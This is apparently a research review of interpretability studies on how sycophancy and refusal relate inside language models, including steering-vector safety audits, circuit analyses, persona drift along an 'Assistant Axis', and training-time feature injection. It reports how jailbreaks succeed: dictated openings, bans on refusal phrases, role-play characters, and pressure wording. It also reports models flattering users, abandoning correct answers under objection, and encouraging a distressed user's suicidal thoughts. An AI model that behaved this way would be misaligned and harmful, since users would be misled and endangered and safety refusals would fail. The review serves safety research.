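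Agreement may also have several forms. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguished agreeing out of warmth from agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. They presented 948 situations with social pressure to Gemma-2-9B, each once with neutral instructions and once with instructions for each of the three modes. They then subtracted the neutral activations to remove the situation's own contribution. From layer 14 on, a simple classifier could identify the mode perfectly from the activations. Another language model, which saw only the replies, identified the correct condition out of five 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It recognized only 18.7% of the replies written to avoid conflict.

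The perfect score is less impressive because each mode had its own instructions, which the activations would reflect in any case. Accuracy was still 96.7% when only the situation suggested a mode, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have relied on patterns in the situations' wording. They also found that the three modes share a dominant direction and differ mainly in weaker components. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' results, because all three modes are forms of agreement, while praise is a different behavior. A standard sycophancy direction may therefore capture agreement fairly well but hardly capture flattery.

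Neither study measured the angle between its directions and the refusal direction. The direction for sycophantic agreement might, for example, oppose the refusal direction while the praise direction does not.

### The steering-vector safety audit

The most direct comparison comes from *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, whose authors at the Technical University of Munich tested six open models. They used Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, Gemma with 7 billion, and four versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. They built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other does not:

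trait vector = average of (activation at the letter of the answer with the trait − activation at the letter of the other answer)

The researchers added or subtracted each vector, scaled by up to 1.5, while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. Each request came in three versions: plainly worded, with an attack instructing the model to begin its reply in a specified way, and with an attack instructing it not to use common refusal phrases.

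Adding the sycophancy vector generally made attacks more successful, and subtracting it roughly reversed the effect. In the published examples, Qwen 14B refused a plain request about counterfeit money even with the vector added. The two attacks obtained counterfeiting instructions only when the vector was added. In these examples, sycophancy made the refusal easier for a weak attack to overcome but did not remove it by itself.

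The sycophancy vector's cosine with the refusal direction was consistently negative, as a shared tendency to accommodate would predict. However, the self-awareness vector's cosine was also negative, and adding that vector alone raised the attack success rate in Qwen 14B from 4% to 42%. Vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AIs had positive cosines and made the models safer. None of these three traits has much to do with pleasing the user, so a negative cosine is not specific to sycophancy.

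To see how well the angle predicts a vector's effect on safety, the researchers calculated

effect = (success rate at 1.5 − success rate at −1.5) / 3

and fitted a straight line through the effects and cosines of each model's vectors. The table shows how much of the variation in effects the cosine explained.

| Model | Plain request | Dictated opening | Forbidden refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
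| Qwen 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

With a dictated opening, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B. There was little variation to explain in Qwen 3B, because steering changed the attack's success by only 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for Qwen 7B. In the other two conditions, the cosine predicted the effects on Qwen 3B fairly well. Each estimate of explained variation is based on only nine vectors, one of which is the sycophancy vector.

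The lines were also much steeper in larger models. With a dictated opening, each 0.1 drop in cosine went with a rise in attack success of 3.7 percentage points per unit of steering in Llama 7B and 19.3 points in Qwen 32B. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the angle. The vectors in larger models may also be longer, which could steepen the lines because the effect of steering depends on both length and angle, and a cosine measures only the angle.

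### A small angle and a large push

A vector can weaken refusal considerably even if it is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. If α is the steering strength, the vector changes the activation's position along the refusal direction by

change = α × length of the vector × cosine

Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts lie 5 units apart along the refusal direction. A sycophancy vector has a length of 20 and a cosine of −0.1 with refusal, so the angle between them is about 96 degrees. At a strength of 1.5, the change is

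1.5 × 20 × (−0.1) = −3

A harmful prompt moves 60% of the way toward the harmless ones. With a vector of length 4, it would move only 0.6 units, or 12% of the way. With the longer vector and the cosine of −0.18 that Zhong and Li measured for their persona direction in Llama, it would move 5.4 units, past the average harmless prompt. A small cosine therefore rules out direct cancellation of refusal only if the added vector is short.

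The same push also moves the activation about 30 units at right angles to the refusal direction. That movement may itself do damage by taking the model into a state it rarely encounters in training. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Such disturbance probably doesn't fully explain the sycophancy vector's effect, because a purely disruptive vector should make a model less safe whether researchers add or subtract it, and subtracting the sycophancy vector generally made the models safer in the Munich experiments.

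### Removing the refusal component

To test whether the overlap with refusal causes the change in safety, the Munich researchers removed the refusal direction from each vector before steering, rather than from the model's activations. In the worked example, this would reduce the change along the refusal direction from −3 to 0 but leave 99.5% of the vector's length. If the overlap were the only cause, the effect on attack success should almost disappear.

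The average effect, counting increases and decreases alike, shrank by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. For Qwen 14B with a dictated opening, the average change in attack success fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. These averages cover all nine traits, so the reduction for sycophancy alone may differ. The overlap with the standard refusal direction seems to cause some of the damage, but most of the damage remains without that overlap.

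This is surprising given how well the cosine predicted the effects. One explanation is that later layers rebuild the part the researchers removed. Another is that a vector opposing the standard refusal direction also tends to oppose other refusal directions. The cosine could then predict the total damage even though the standard direction accounts for only a small share of it.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) followed up on the second explanation. They trained a program to find the direction whose removal from a vector best preserves safety, instead of using the standard refusal direction. They tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and accepting correction, but not sycophancy. The table shows the average attack success rate.

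| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard direction undid 13% of the damage in Qwen2.5-7B, 45% in Qwen2.5-14B and 15% in Llama. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The training rewarded the program for increasing refusal as well as restoring it, so part of the improvement may come from making the models more cautious than before. Even so, the standard direction can miss much of what makes a vector harmful. A sycophancy vector could similarly oppose refusal more strongly than its cosine with the standard direction suggests.

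### Separate features in Llama 3.1

A small study posted on an online forum appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It searched for sparse autoencoder features that influence both sycophancy and refusal in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the public Llama Scope autoencoders. For refusal, it compared harmful with harmless prompts. For sycophancy, it took exam questions that the model answered correctly with a probability above 80% and added a sentence saying that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer.

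The study found no overlap between the top features for refusal and those for sycophancy, whether it included up to 5, 10 or 20 features per layer. At each layer examined between 7 and 25, it selected features that pointed in nearly the same direction as the behavior. It then estimated how much each one contributed to the model's output by gradually changing it from its value in one condition to its value in the other. The features that mattered most for refusal appeared around layer 8 and peaked at layer 11, while those for sycophancy rose around layers 14 and 15 and peaked at layer 18.

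The refusal result looks fairly solid. The method recovered features that earlier research had linked to refusal. The strongest one had values above 21 on several harmful prompts and at most about 3 on the harmless ones tested. The main sycophancy feature is harder to interpret. It was about ten times as active when the prompt mentioned the other AIs, but it also responded to logical and mathematical notation in neutral prompts.

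The absence of shared features is weaker evidence than it seems. From layer 13 on, no refusal feature had enough influence to be counted, so the lists could not overlap there. The autoencoders also learned their features from the base model, before the assistant training in which models learn most of their refusals. Finally, the study covers only one model and one kind of pressure.

### Why the two results are compatible

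A sycophancy vector can point against a refusal vector without the two sharing any features. Sparse autoencoder features cannot take negative values, so opposite directions generally require separate features. The forum study also kept only features that pointed the same way as each behavior. If sycophancy opposes refusal, we would therefore expect two separate lists of features. To detect that opposition, the study would have needed to look for sycophancy features that point against the refusal direction.

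The two studies also measured different things under the name of sycophancy, as did the others.

| Study | What the researchers contrasted | What else the direction may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Buchan | Agreeing and disagreeing with the user's opinion | Agreement in general |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreeing with a false claim and other replies | The falsehood of the reply |
| Jain and colleagues | The same situation with and without instructions for a mode | The instructions themselves |
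| *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | The letters of sycophantic and other answers | The letter itself, unless A and B are balanced |
| Forum study | Questions with and without the claim about three other AIs | Weight given to outside evidence |

The forum study's sentence about other AIs doesn't state the user's wish or opinion. A model that follows it may be treating the agreement of three AIs as evidence, as Shapira and colleagues' account would suggest. The peak at layer 18 also fits other work on multiple-choice questions, where a user's opinion began to redirect Llama's answer between layers 16 and 19. The peak may therefore show where the model settles on an answer under any kind of influence.

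The Munich vectors come from multiple-choice answers too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found, according to its title, that requiring a model to answer with a letter weakens refusal. Both answers in each pair are letters, so subtraction should cancel much of that effect, but a vector computed in this setting may still differ from one computed in open conversation. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses two sycophancy directions, one from the end of the prompt and one averaged over the reply, and so avoids treating these settings as equivalent.

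Both studies located refusal by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, so the refusal peak at layer 11 may partly reflect where the model detects that a request is harmful. If so, the seven-layer gap is between detecting harm and choosing an answer, and is weak evidence of where accommodation might interfere with the decision to refuse. In Zhong and Li's experiment, removing the persona direction at layer 22 still restored most refusals, so at least some of the processing that matters for refusal in Llama happens well after layer 11.

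Two directions at right angles, with a cosine of zero, can still affect the same decision. Suppose that a late layer makes the model refuse whenever its harm signal exceeds its accommodation signal by at least 2. A harmful request gives a harm signal of 5. If the accommodation signal is 0, the difference is 5 and the model refuses. If insistence raises the accommodation signal to 4 without changing the harm signal, the difference falls to 1 and the model complies.

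The angles suggest a partial connection between sycophancy and refusal. Adding a sycophancy vector makes attacks more successful and subtracting it has roughly the opposite effect, which is evidence against complete separation. Vectors for traits unrelated to pleasing the user also weaken refusal, so there is little support for a single tendency to accommodate. Both results fit the hypothesis of different routes to a common late stage, but a cosine of zero would have fitted it too, so these measurements hardly test it.

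Most of this evidence concerns models agreeing with claims and opinions, not models giving a warning and then withdrawing it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failed search for a direction linked to the second behavior, so for the patient who keeps asking about sertraline, there may be no single direction to compare with refusal.

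## Tests that alter the directions while the model runs

Steering can show that a direction influences a behavior, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. Similarly, pulling the handbrake stops a car, though drivers normally use the pedal. Most of the evidence linking sycophancy vectors to refusal comes from steering, so it has this weakness. Stronger tests damage or replace part of the model's computation, then check how much of the lost behavior the direction accounts for.

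### Circuits before and after a vector

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, applies such tests to refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. A model's components pass information along connections called edges, and a circuit is a set of edges that can produce some effect largely on its own. The researchers split the network at the layer where they measured each direction. The circuit before that layer contains the edges that set the activation's position along the direction, and the circuit after it contains the edges that carry a change in that position through to the reply.

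They scored each circuit by leaving only its edges intact and corrupting the rest:

faithfulness = (result with only the circuit intact − result with everything corrupted) / (normal result − result with everything corrupted)

For refusal, 699 of the 260,956 edges before the vector were enough to reach 99% faithfulness, above the 85% required for a circuit to count as faithful. After the vector, 8,000 edges carried nearly all the effect of steering. Steering against refusal cut the refusal rate from 98% to 3%, or to 9% when it could act only through those 8,000 edges. Steering had no effect when those edges were blocked.

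The researchers then switched off the 3,000 edges that contributed most to the model's position along the refusal direction. The log-odds of refusing (the natural logarithm of the odds) fell from 4.943 to −9.734, which means from about 140 to 1 in favor to about 17,000 to 1 against. Switching off random sets of edges instead left the log-odds above 4.5. When the researchers put back only the position along the refusal direction, the log-odds rose to 4.099, or about 60 to 1 in favor. The share of the loss recovered was

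(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

Steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80 to 39 out of 100. The circuit after the vector was again small, with 2,998 edges carrying almost the whole effect. The circuit before the vector, however, was much broader. For a direction computed from the model's replies, even 14,656 edges reached only 77% faithfulness.

The researchers tested how much of ordinary sycophancy this direction explains. They ran each question twice, once with instructions to be sycophantic and once with instructions not to be, and measured how strongly the model favored a sycophantic answer over a normal one in each run. Then they replaced parts of the activations in the sycophantic run with the matching parts from the other run.

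| Part of the activations replaced | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|
| Only the position along the sycophancy direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that position | 48.5% |
| The whole activation | 80.8% |

Most of the difference lay outside the sycophancy direction. A vector can therefore reduce sycophancy effectively and still miss most of what makes the model sycophantic. The experiment also used instructions to make the model sycophantic, so the result may not hold for a user who pleads or insists.

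The 94.2% and the 29.7% come from different tests, so they don't establish that refusal depends on one direction and sycophancy on many. For refusal, the researchers damaged edges chosen because they feed the refusal direction, so restoring the position along that direction should repair most of the damage. For sycophancy, they started from a difference that instructions had produced throughout the model. A matching test for refusal would replace the position along the refusal direction in a harmful prompt with its value from a harmless one, and compare the effect with replacing everything else.

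Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report no comparison between the refusal circuit and the sycophancy circuit, although this is the comparison that would best show whether the two traits share machinery. It looks feasible. They measured the refusal direction and one of their two sycophancy directions at the same layer, and ranked the same 260,956 edges for both. Two sets of 3,000 edges chosen at random from that number would share about

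3,000 × 3,000 / 260,956 ≈ 34 edges

A much larger overlap would suggest a shared mechanism. But some edges probably matter for almost any direction, so researchers would also need a third, unrelated trait for comparison.

### Looking for a capitulation direction

Telling a model to be sycophantic is a poor substitute for having a user object to a correct answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, by Aamir and Bin Adil, looks for a direction linked to giving way under such objections. Two small models answered trivia questions, the user objected in one of four scripted ways, and the models answered again. The table shows how often they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

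| The user's objection | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Everyone else says the answer is wrong | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| The user is an expert | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| The answer upsets the user | 37.7% | 52.4% |

Emotional appeals worked best on Llama but tied for last on Qwen. They worked better than plain doubt on Llama and worse on Qwen, and both differences were statistically significant. Llama also dropped its answer without choosing another in 8.2% of conversations, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. A ranking of tactics from one model therefore can't safely be applied to another.

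To find a direction, Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the activations just before the model's second answer. They compared conversations in which the model switched its answer with conversations about the same question in which it kept its answer. The direction looked convincing in a pilot with 52 conversations. Given one conversation of each kind, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

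The apparent success came from having too many coordinates. Each activation had 1,536, about 30 for every conversation, and with that many, some direction will separate almost any two small groups. The researchers therefore left out all conversations about one question, computed the direction from the rest, and tested it on those they had left out. Accuracy in the pilot fell to 53%. They also ran the procedure with shuffled labels, to see what scores meaningless data would produce, and on a difference they knew existed, between prompts with and without an objection. They had decided beforehand that a usable direction must score at least 70%.

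With the full data, the best direction scored 58.2% for Qwen, barely above the 57.4% threshold from shuffled labels, and 54.8% for Llama, below its threshold of 58.1%. The known difference, whether an objection had been added, scored 100% in both models. This is reassuring, but it is an easy check because an added objection changes the text itself, while conversations that end in switching and in holding firm can contain identical objections. The shuffled labels are a better guide to how small an effect the test could detect. According to Aamir and Bin Adil, a true score of about 62% to 65% would have comfortably passed that threshold.

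The result rules out a strong signal at one point in two very small models, but there could still be a signal in larger models, in several directions at once or in individual attention heads. Aamir and Bin Adil note that *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* had similar trouble steering with directions from the main activations, which combine the output of all components, but succeeded with a few heads in the middle layers.

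*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a direction that does steer capitulation. It compares several ways of computing such a direction from replies to exam questions. The most effective direction came from replies to which the researchers had added explicit wording, such as an apology before a changed answer or a statement of confidence before an unchanged one. The two findings are compatible, because a direction built from the language of giving way could make a model give way even if nothing earlier in the activations predicts when it will do so without steering.

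### Agreement as a side effect

Sycophancy vectors also tend to change more than sycophancy. Buchan's steering reduced empty agreement far more than agreement with true statements, but further tests make it less likely that the vector was even partly specific to empty agreement. Llama's activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied largely different regions, yet the steering direction overlapped with both almost equally. Buchan suspects that the difference in effect arises later, as the model writes its reply.

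The results also depended on the conversation's tone. The original prompt told the model to talk like a friend. Without that instruction, its agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% before any steering. In this neutral setting, where there was little sycophancy left to remove, steering cut agreement with well-established facts from 100% to 70%. Steering of the same strength in the friendly setting cut it by only 3%.

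*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found the same problem when steering in the other direction. Strong steering toward sycophancy made models favor the answer "Agree" even when the sycophantic answer was to disagree. The steered models were still strongly sycophantic in open-ended replies, so the vectors seem to capture both sycophancy and a preference for saying yes.

These results make it more plausible that the sycophancy vectors in the steering-vector safety audit opposed refusal partly because refusing is a way of saying no. Buchan raises the reverse possibility but doesn't test it. Steering toward disagreement may partly activate refusal, which would explain some of the drop in how often the model agreed with facts.

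### The Assistant Axis

Training turns a model that can imitate many characters into one that normally plays a helpful assistant. Persuasion attacks and everyday pressure might both draw the model out of that character, which could weaken its judgment in both cases even if the two don't resemble each other. The shared cause would then be the departure from the assistant character rather than a sycophancy direction. The best evidence for this possibility comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

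They began with 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. For each one, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play the character, giving 1,200 replies. A second model checked which replies actually stayed in character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the words of those replies, did the same for replies the model gave as itself, and computed

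Assistant Axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the characters

They also found the line along which the characters differed most, without using the assistant's replies. It ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the assistant near one end. In the middle layer of every model, the line's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71. The axis therefore seems to reflect a real feature of how these models represent characters.

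Lu and colleagues then tested jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. Across 1,100 combinations of character and request, these attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the requests alone. Steering toward the assistant made harmful replies much less common, mostly without increasing refusals. The models usually still answered but turned the conversation toward something harmless.

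Ordinary conversations also moved the models along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability tended to cause drift, while technical questions and requests for practical instructions tended to prevent it.

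The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% in how far the model moved from its previous position. The drift therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said, and less on a gradual loss of character. In one conversation, Qwen moved far from the assistant end of the axis after the user told it to play a dealer in inside information. It moved back as the user asked for ordinary explanations, then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. Earlier messages still matter indirectly because they influence what users say next.

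### Keeping the model in character

Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. It leaves the activation alone while the model is close enough to the assistant and pushes it back when it is not:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

In the formula, h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis with length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed along that axis. If τ is 5 and the activation's position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of v and raises the position to 5. The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical position and applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

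Capping reduced harmful replies to the character-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The attacks had originally succeeded on about two thirds or more of requests, so at least a quarter still received a harmful reply. The capped models performed as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold after comparing how different settings affected safety and capability.

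The evidence for emotional conversations comes from individual cases. In one, Llama drifted away from its assistant persona as a simulated user in distress grew attached to it, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. In another, Qwen endorsed a user's growing delusion that the model was conscious. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognized the signs of serious distress and Qwen responded more cautiously. These cases suggest that capping can help in both settings, but they provide no failure rate to compare with the 60%.

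The jailbreaks in Lu and colleagues' main experiments all assign the model a character. None is a persuasion prompt like those the Wharton researchers or Zeng and colleagues used. The axis therefore connects role-play attacks with emotional conversations, but it is unknown whether a claim of authority or a small prior favor moves a model along it. Lu and colleagues also did not ask the simulated users to press the model repeatedly to give up a correct answer.

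### Emotional intensity and critical roles

Emotion is a rival explanation for why refusal and sycophancy might change together. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed activation vectors for 27 emotions from labeled texts, then found the two directions that best matched the models' own ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is (psychologists call intensity "arousal"). Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the arousal direction changed both refusal and agreement with users.

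| Measure | Less arousal | No steering | More arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 93.5% | 86.5% | 59.5% |
| Agrees with the user's political opinion | 61% | 78% | 84% |

Random directions had almost no effect on either measure. The arousal direction also changed refusal in two Qwen models, though only with much stronger steering. A single direction can therefore make a model both more compliant with harmful requests and more agreeable, as the hypothesis of one tendency to accommodate predicts.

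Sun, Yan and colleagues propose a narrower explanation. Refusals and helpful answers begin with different words, and the directions for emotion happen to make some of those words more likely. In Llama, 77% of refusals had "I can't" at the start, while no helpful answers did. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 such words so that the model could not adjust them during the reply, the refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, even without steering. Freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. The emotion directions may therefore affect refusal through the choice of words at the output rather than through an earlier decision to please.

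The explanation is better supported for refusal than for sycophancy, because the sycophancy tests were multiple-choice and did not depend on phrases such as "I can't." The label "arousal" is also uncertain, because positions along that direction correlated at only 0.23 with people's ratings of single words, compared with 0.71 for pleasantness.

The direction of the effect does not predict what an upset user will achieve. When the researchers placed negative emotional statements before prompts, the activations moved toward less arousal and refusal increased. This agrees with Miao and colleagues' finding that distress made models less helpful.

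Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used some of Lu and colleagues' character vectors to reduce sycophancy. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B toward a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge while the models answered philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion. On average, these vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. Each had a cosine similarity below 0.17 in absolute value with the purpose-built vector, so directions that barely overlap can have similar effects.

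Random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, and their effects varied widely, which weakens the Qwen result. In Gemma, random vectors had very little effect. Qwen still answered 16 factual questions correctly when steered toward the skeptic or the judge. This small check suggests that these vectors did not simply make it contradict everything. Steering toward agreeable characters, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy.

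Each vector points from the assistant's activation toward another character, and steering the models along it made them less sycophantic. This is evidence against treating sycophancy as a departure from the assistant. Without steering, as ordinary assistants, Gemma sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. Anchoring a model more firmly to the assistant may do little to reduce this kind of sycophancy, because the assistant already agrees too readily.

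### Shared mechanism or shared symptom

A common shift in persona would be a shared mechanism if both kinds of pressure caused it before the model gave way, and if preventing it helped the model resist both. But the shift may be only a shared symptom, because harmful replies may sound less like an assistant whatever produced them. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the reply itself, so it is hard to tell from their measurements of drift which explanation is right. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that successful jailbreaks strongly activated an "evil" character that researchers had trained into a model, while failed harmful requests did not. But a harmful reply and a refusal would differ in this way regardless of their cause.

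One of Lu and colleagues' experiments avoids the problem. They told Qwen to play a character, asked it an unrelated question, and then asked for something harmful in the next message. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful. Across the three models, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so this distance explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. Together with the effect of capping, this is good evidence that persona drift contributes to harmful replies.

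But distance alone does not determine what the model will do. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. *Social Priors* (2026) likewise reports that the axis measures departure from the default character, but not which character replaces it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found several separate features that move a model along a similar axis. A role-play attack and a distressed user could therefore produce the same reading through different processes. Moving the model back along the axis could help in both cases without showing that they have the same cause.

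A model can also stop refusing without moving away from the assistant's end of the axis. Zhong and Li's "compliant" persona nearly eliminated refusals in Llama. Its cosine with their version of the Assistant Axis was +0.10 in Llama and +0.13 in Qwen, so adding it moved the models slightly toward the assistant, and a cap on drift would not have taken effect. The refusal direction was also nearly at right angles to the axis, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06.

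The restored refusals in Zhong and Li's experiment are weaker evidence for a common late stage than they appear. Zhong and Li computed the persona direction by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to withhold and deflect, so the direction partly represents not refusing. They also removed it at or just after the layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later restored refusal to only 49.8%. Adding the refusal direction back provides better evidence. In late layers, this raised the refusal rate from 1.6% to as much as 65.5%, but in earlier layers it raised the rate only to 2.6%. Zhong and Li warn, however, that the early addition may have caused a failure of its own.

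Persona drift is therefore a plausible shared mechanism for role-play attacks and some emotional conversations, but nobody has shown that it connects persuasion attacks with everyday pressure. The sertraline example suggests it may not. A patient who confides in the model and begs for permission to stop sends the kind of message that tends to cause drift. The false psychiatrist asks a technical question in professional language, which tends to keep the model in its usual character. If both get the same bad advice, capping should make the model less likely to give it to the patient but have little effect on its answer to the false psychiatrist.

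## Training experiments that change one behavior and measure the other

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so its effects last, whereas steering changes a model only while researchers apply it. If sycophancy and weak refusals share a cause, training against one should also reduce the other. The two probably have separate causes if the untrained behavior stays the same.

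A change in both behaviors is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) can weaken refusal even when the examples are harmless. Researchers therefore need a comparison model that has had the same amount of training on something else.

### Supplying sycophancy during training

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of three Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters, on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. In each model, they had already found the sparse autoencoder feature that best separated sycophantic from independent answers. In some training runs, they added that feature's direction to the activations, at a strength β, whenever the model was predicting part of an answer. They stopped adding it before testing the models.

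When researchers add this direction to a running model, the model becomes more sycophantic. Adding it during training had the opposite effect once training was over. The likely reason is that the added activation already does part of the work of producing a sycophantic answer, so the weights have less to learn, much as someone who rides an electric bicycle builds less leg muscle. Wang and colleagues call the method compensatory feature injection and illustrate it with a simplified formula. Let a be the model's own contribution along the direction, a₀ its value before training, and a† the value that the training answers require. Let w be the pull of those answers and ρ the model's resistance to change. Training then settles at

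a = [w(a† − β) + ρa₀] / (w + ρ)

Suppose a₀ = 0, a† = 10, w = 3 and ρ = 1. Without injection, the model ends up at 7.5. With β = 5, it ends up at 3.75, so it shows half as much learned sycophancy once the injection stops. With β = −5, the weights have to offset the injection, and the model ends up at 11.25.

Injecting the chosen feature changed sycophancy in the predicted directions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 35B model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of 400 test prompts. With an injection of β = 5, it did so for 131, a drop of 53.5 percentage points. Negative injection increased sycophancy in all three models. At small strengths, reversing the sign of the injection changed sycophancy more for the chosen feature than for any of three random features. At larger strengths, random features could reduce sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the chosen feature did.

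### Little change on plain requests

Wang and colleagues then gave the same models 296 plainly worded harmful requests. In the 35B model, sycophancy had dropped sharply, but refusal rose by only 1.7 points, or five requests. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal by 7.1. The 9B model also became much less sycophantic and refused slightly less often. Negative injection made all three models considerably more sycophantic, but refusal stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B model and fell modestly in the 2B model.

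These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single tendency to accommodate determines how a model responds to any harmful request. The design should have favored finding a connection, because harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of conflict used to choose the feature and made up about a seventh of the sycophancy test. Some random features raised refusal at least as much as the chosen one, so even the small gain in the 35B model may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

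### The same requests with praise or disappointment

A plain request puts little social pressure on the model, so Wang and colleagues repeated the 296 requests with a short addition that expressed praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urged the model to help. Each request got one of the four additions, in a fresh conversation. The table shows how often the models refused. The injected versions here received stronger injections than those in the test of plain requests.

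| Model | Version | Plain request | With pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Before fine-tuning | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Fine-tuned on sycophantic answers | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Fine-tuned with injection | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Before fine-tuning | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Fine-tuned on sycophantic answers | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Fine-tuned with injection | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | Before fine-tuning | 88.9% | 91.9% |
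| 35B | Fine-tuned on sycophantic answers | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B | Fine-tuned with injection | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Training on sycophantic answers lowered refusal under pressure by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B and 27.7 in the 35B. The injected versions refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often than those without injection. For the 35B model, that gain is about 95% of the drop.

Chance cannot explain the difference in the larger models. Wang and colleagues looked at requests that both fine-tuned versions of a model refused when asked plainly. For the 35B model, pressure got harmful help from only the version without injection on 54 of these requests, and from only the injected version on none. For the 9B model, the counts were 29 and 2.

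The 2B model's results do not fit the idea of recovery under pressure. With the injection, it refused plain requests 33.8 points more often, about twice its gain under pressure, so it had become more inclined to refuse in general. At half that injection strength, it refused plain requests 7.1 points less often. In the larger models, most of the gain appeared only under pressure. Subtracting the change on plain requests leaves a gain of 16.2 points for the 9B model and 20.9 for the 35B.

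### What the added pressure contained

Before fine-tuning, all three models refused more often with the added pressure than without it. Some of the wording may have made the requests look suspicious. Besides appealing to the model's goodwill, all four additions demand a direct answer, and two tell the model not to refuse. A model that resists them may be less eager to please, or it may just be less likely to obey an instruction not to refuse. To find out which, researchers would have to test the praise and the instruction separately.

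Wang and colleagues report no random-feature control for the pressure test, although random features had matched the chosen one on plain requests. The stronger injections make this control more important. For the 35B model, they used a strength of β = 30, which is outside the range where they had seen no obvious damage to its answers, though only 2% of this version's answers were repetitive or unclear. They chose which versions to show after looking at sycophancy and answer quality, and they describe the revised training settings as exploratory.

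The training answers may also have taught harmful compliance directly. If the 1,000 training answers had the same mix of conflicts as the sycophancy test, about 140 of them showed the model going along with a harmful request. Injection could then have preserved refusal by weakening the effect of those examples, regardless of its effect on sycophancy in general.

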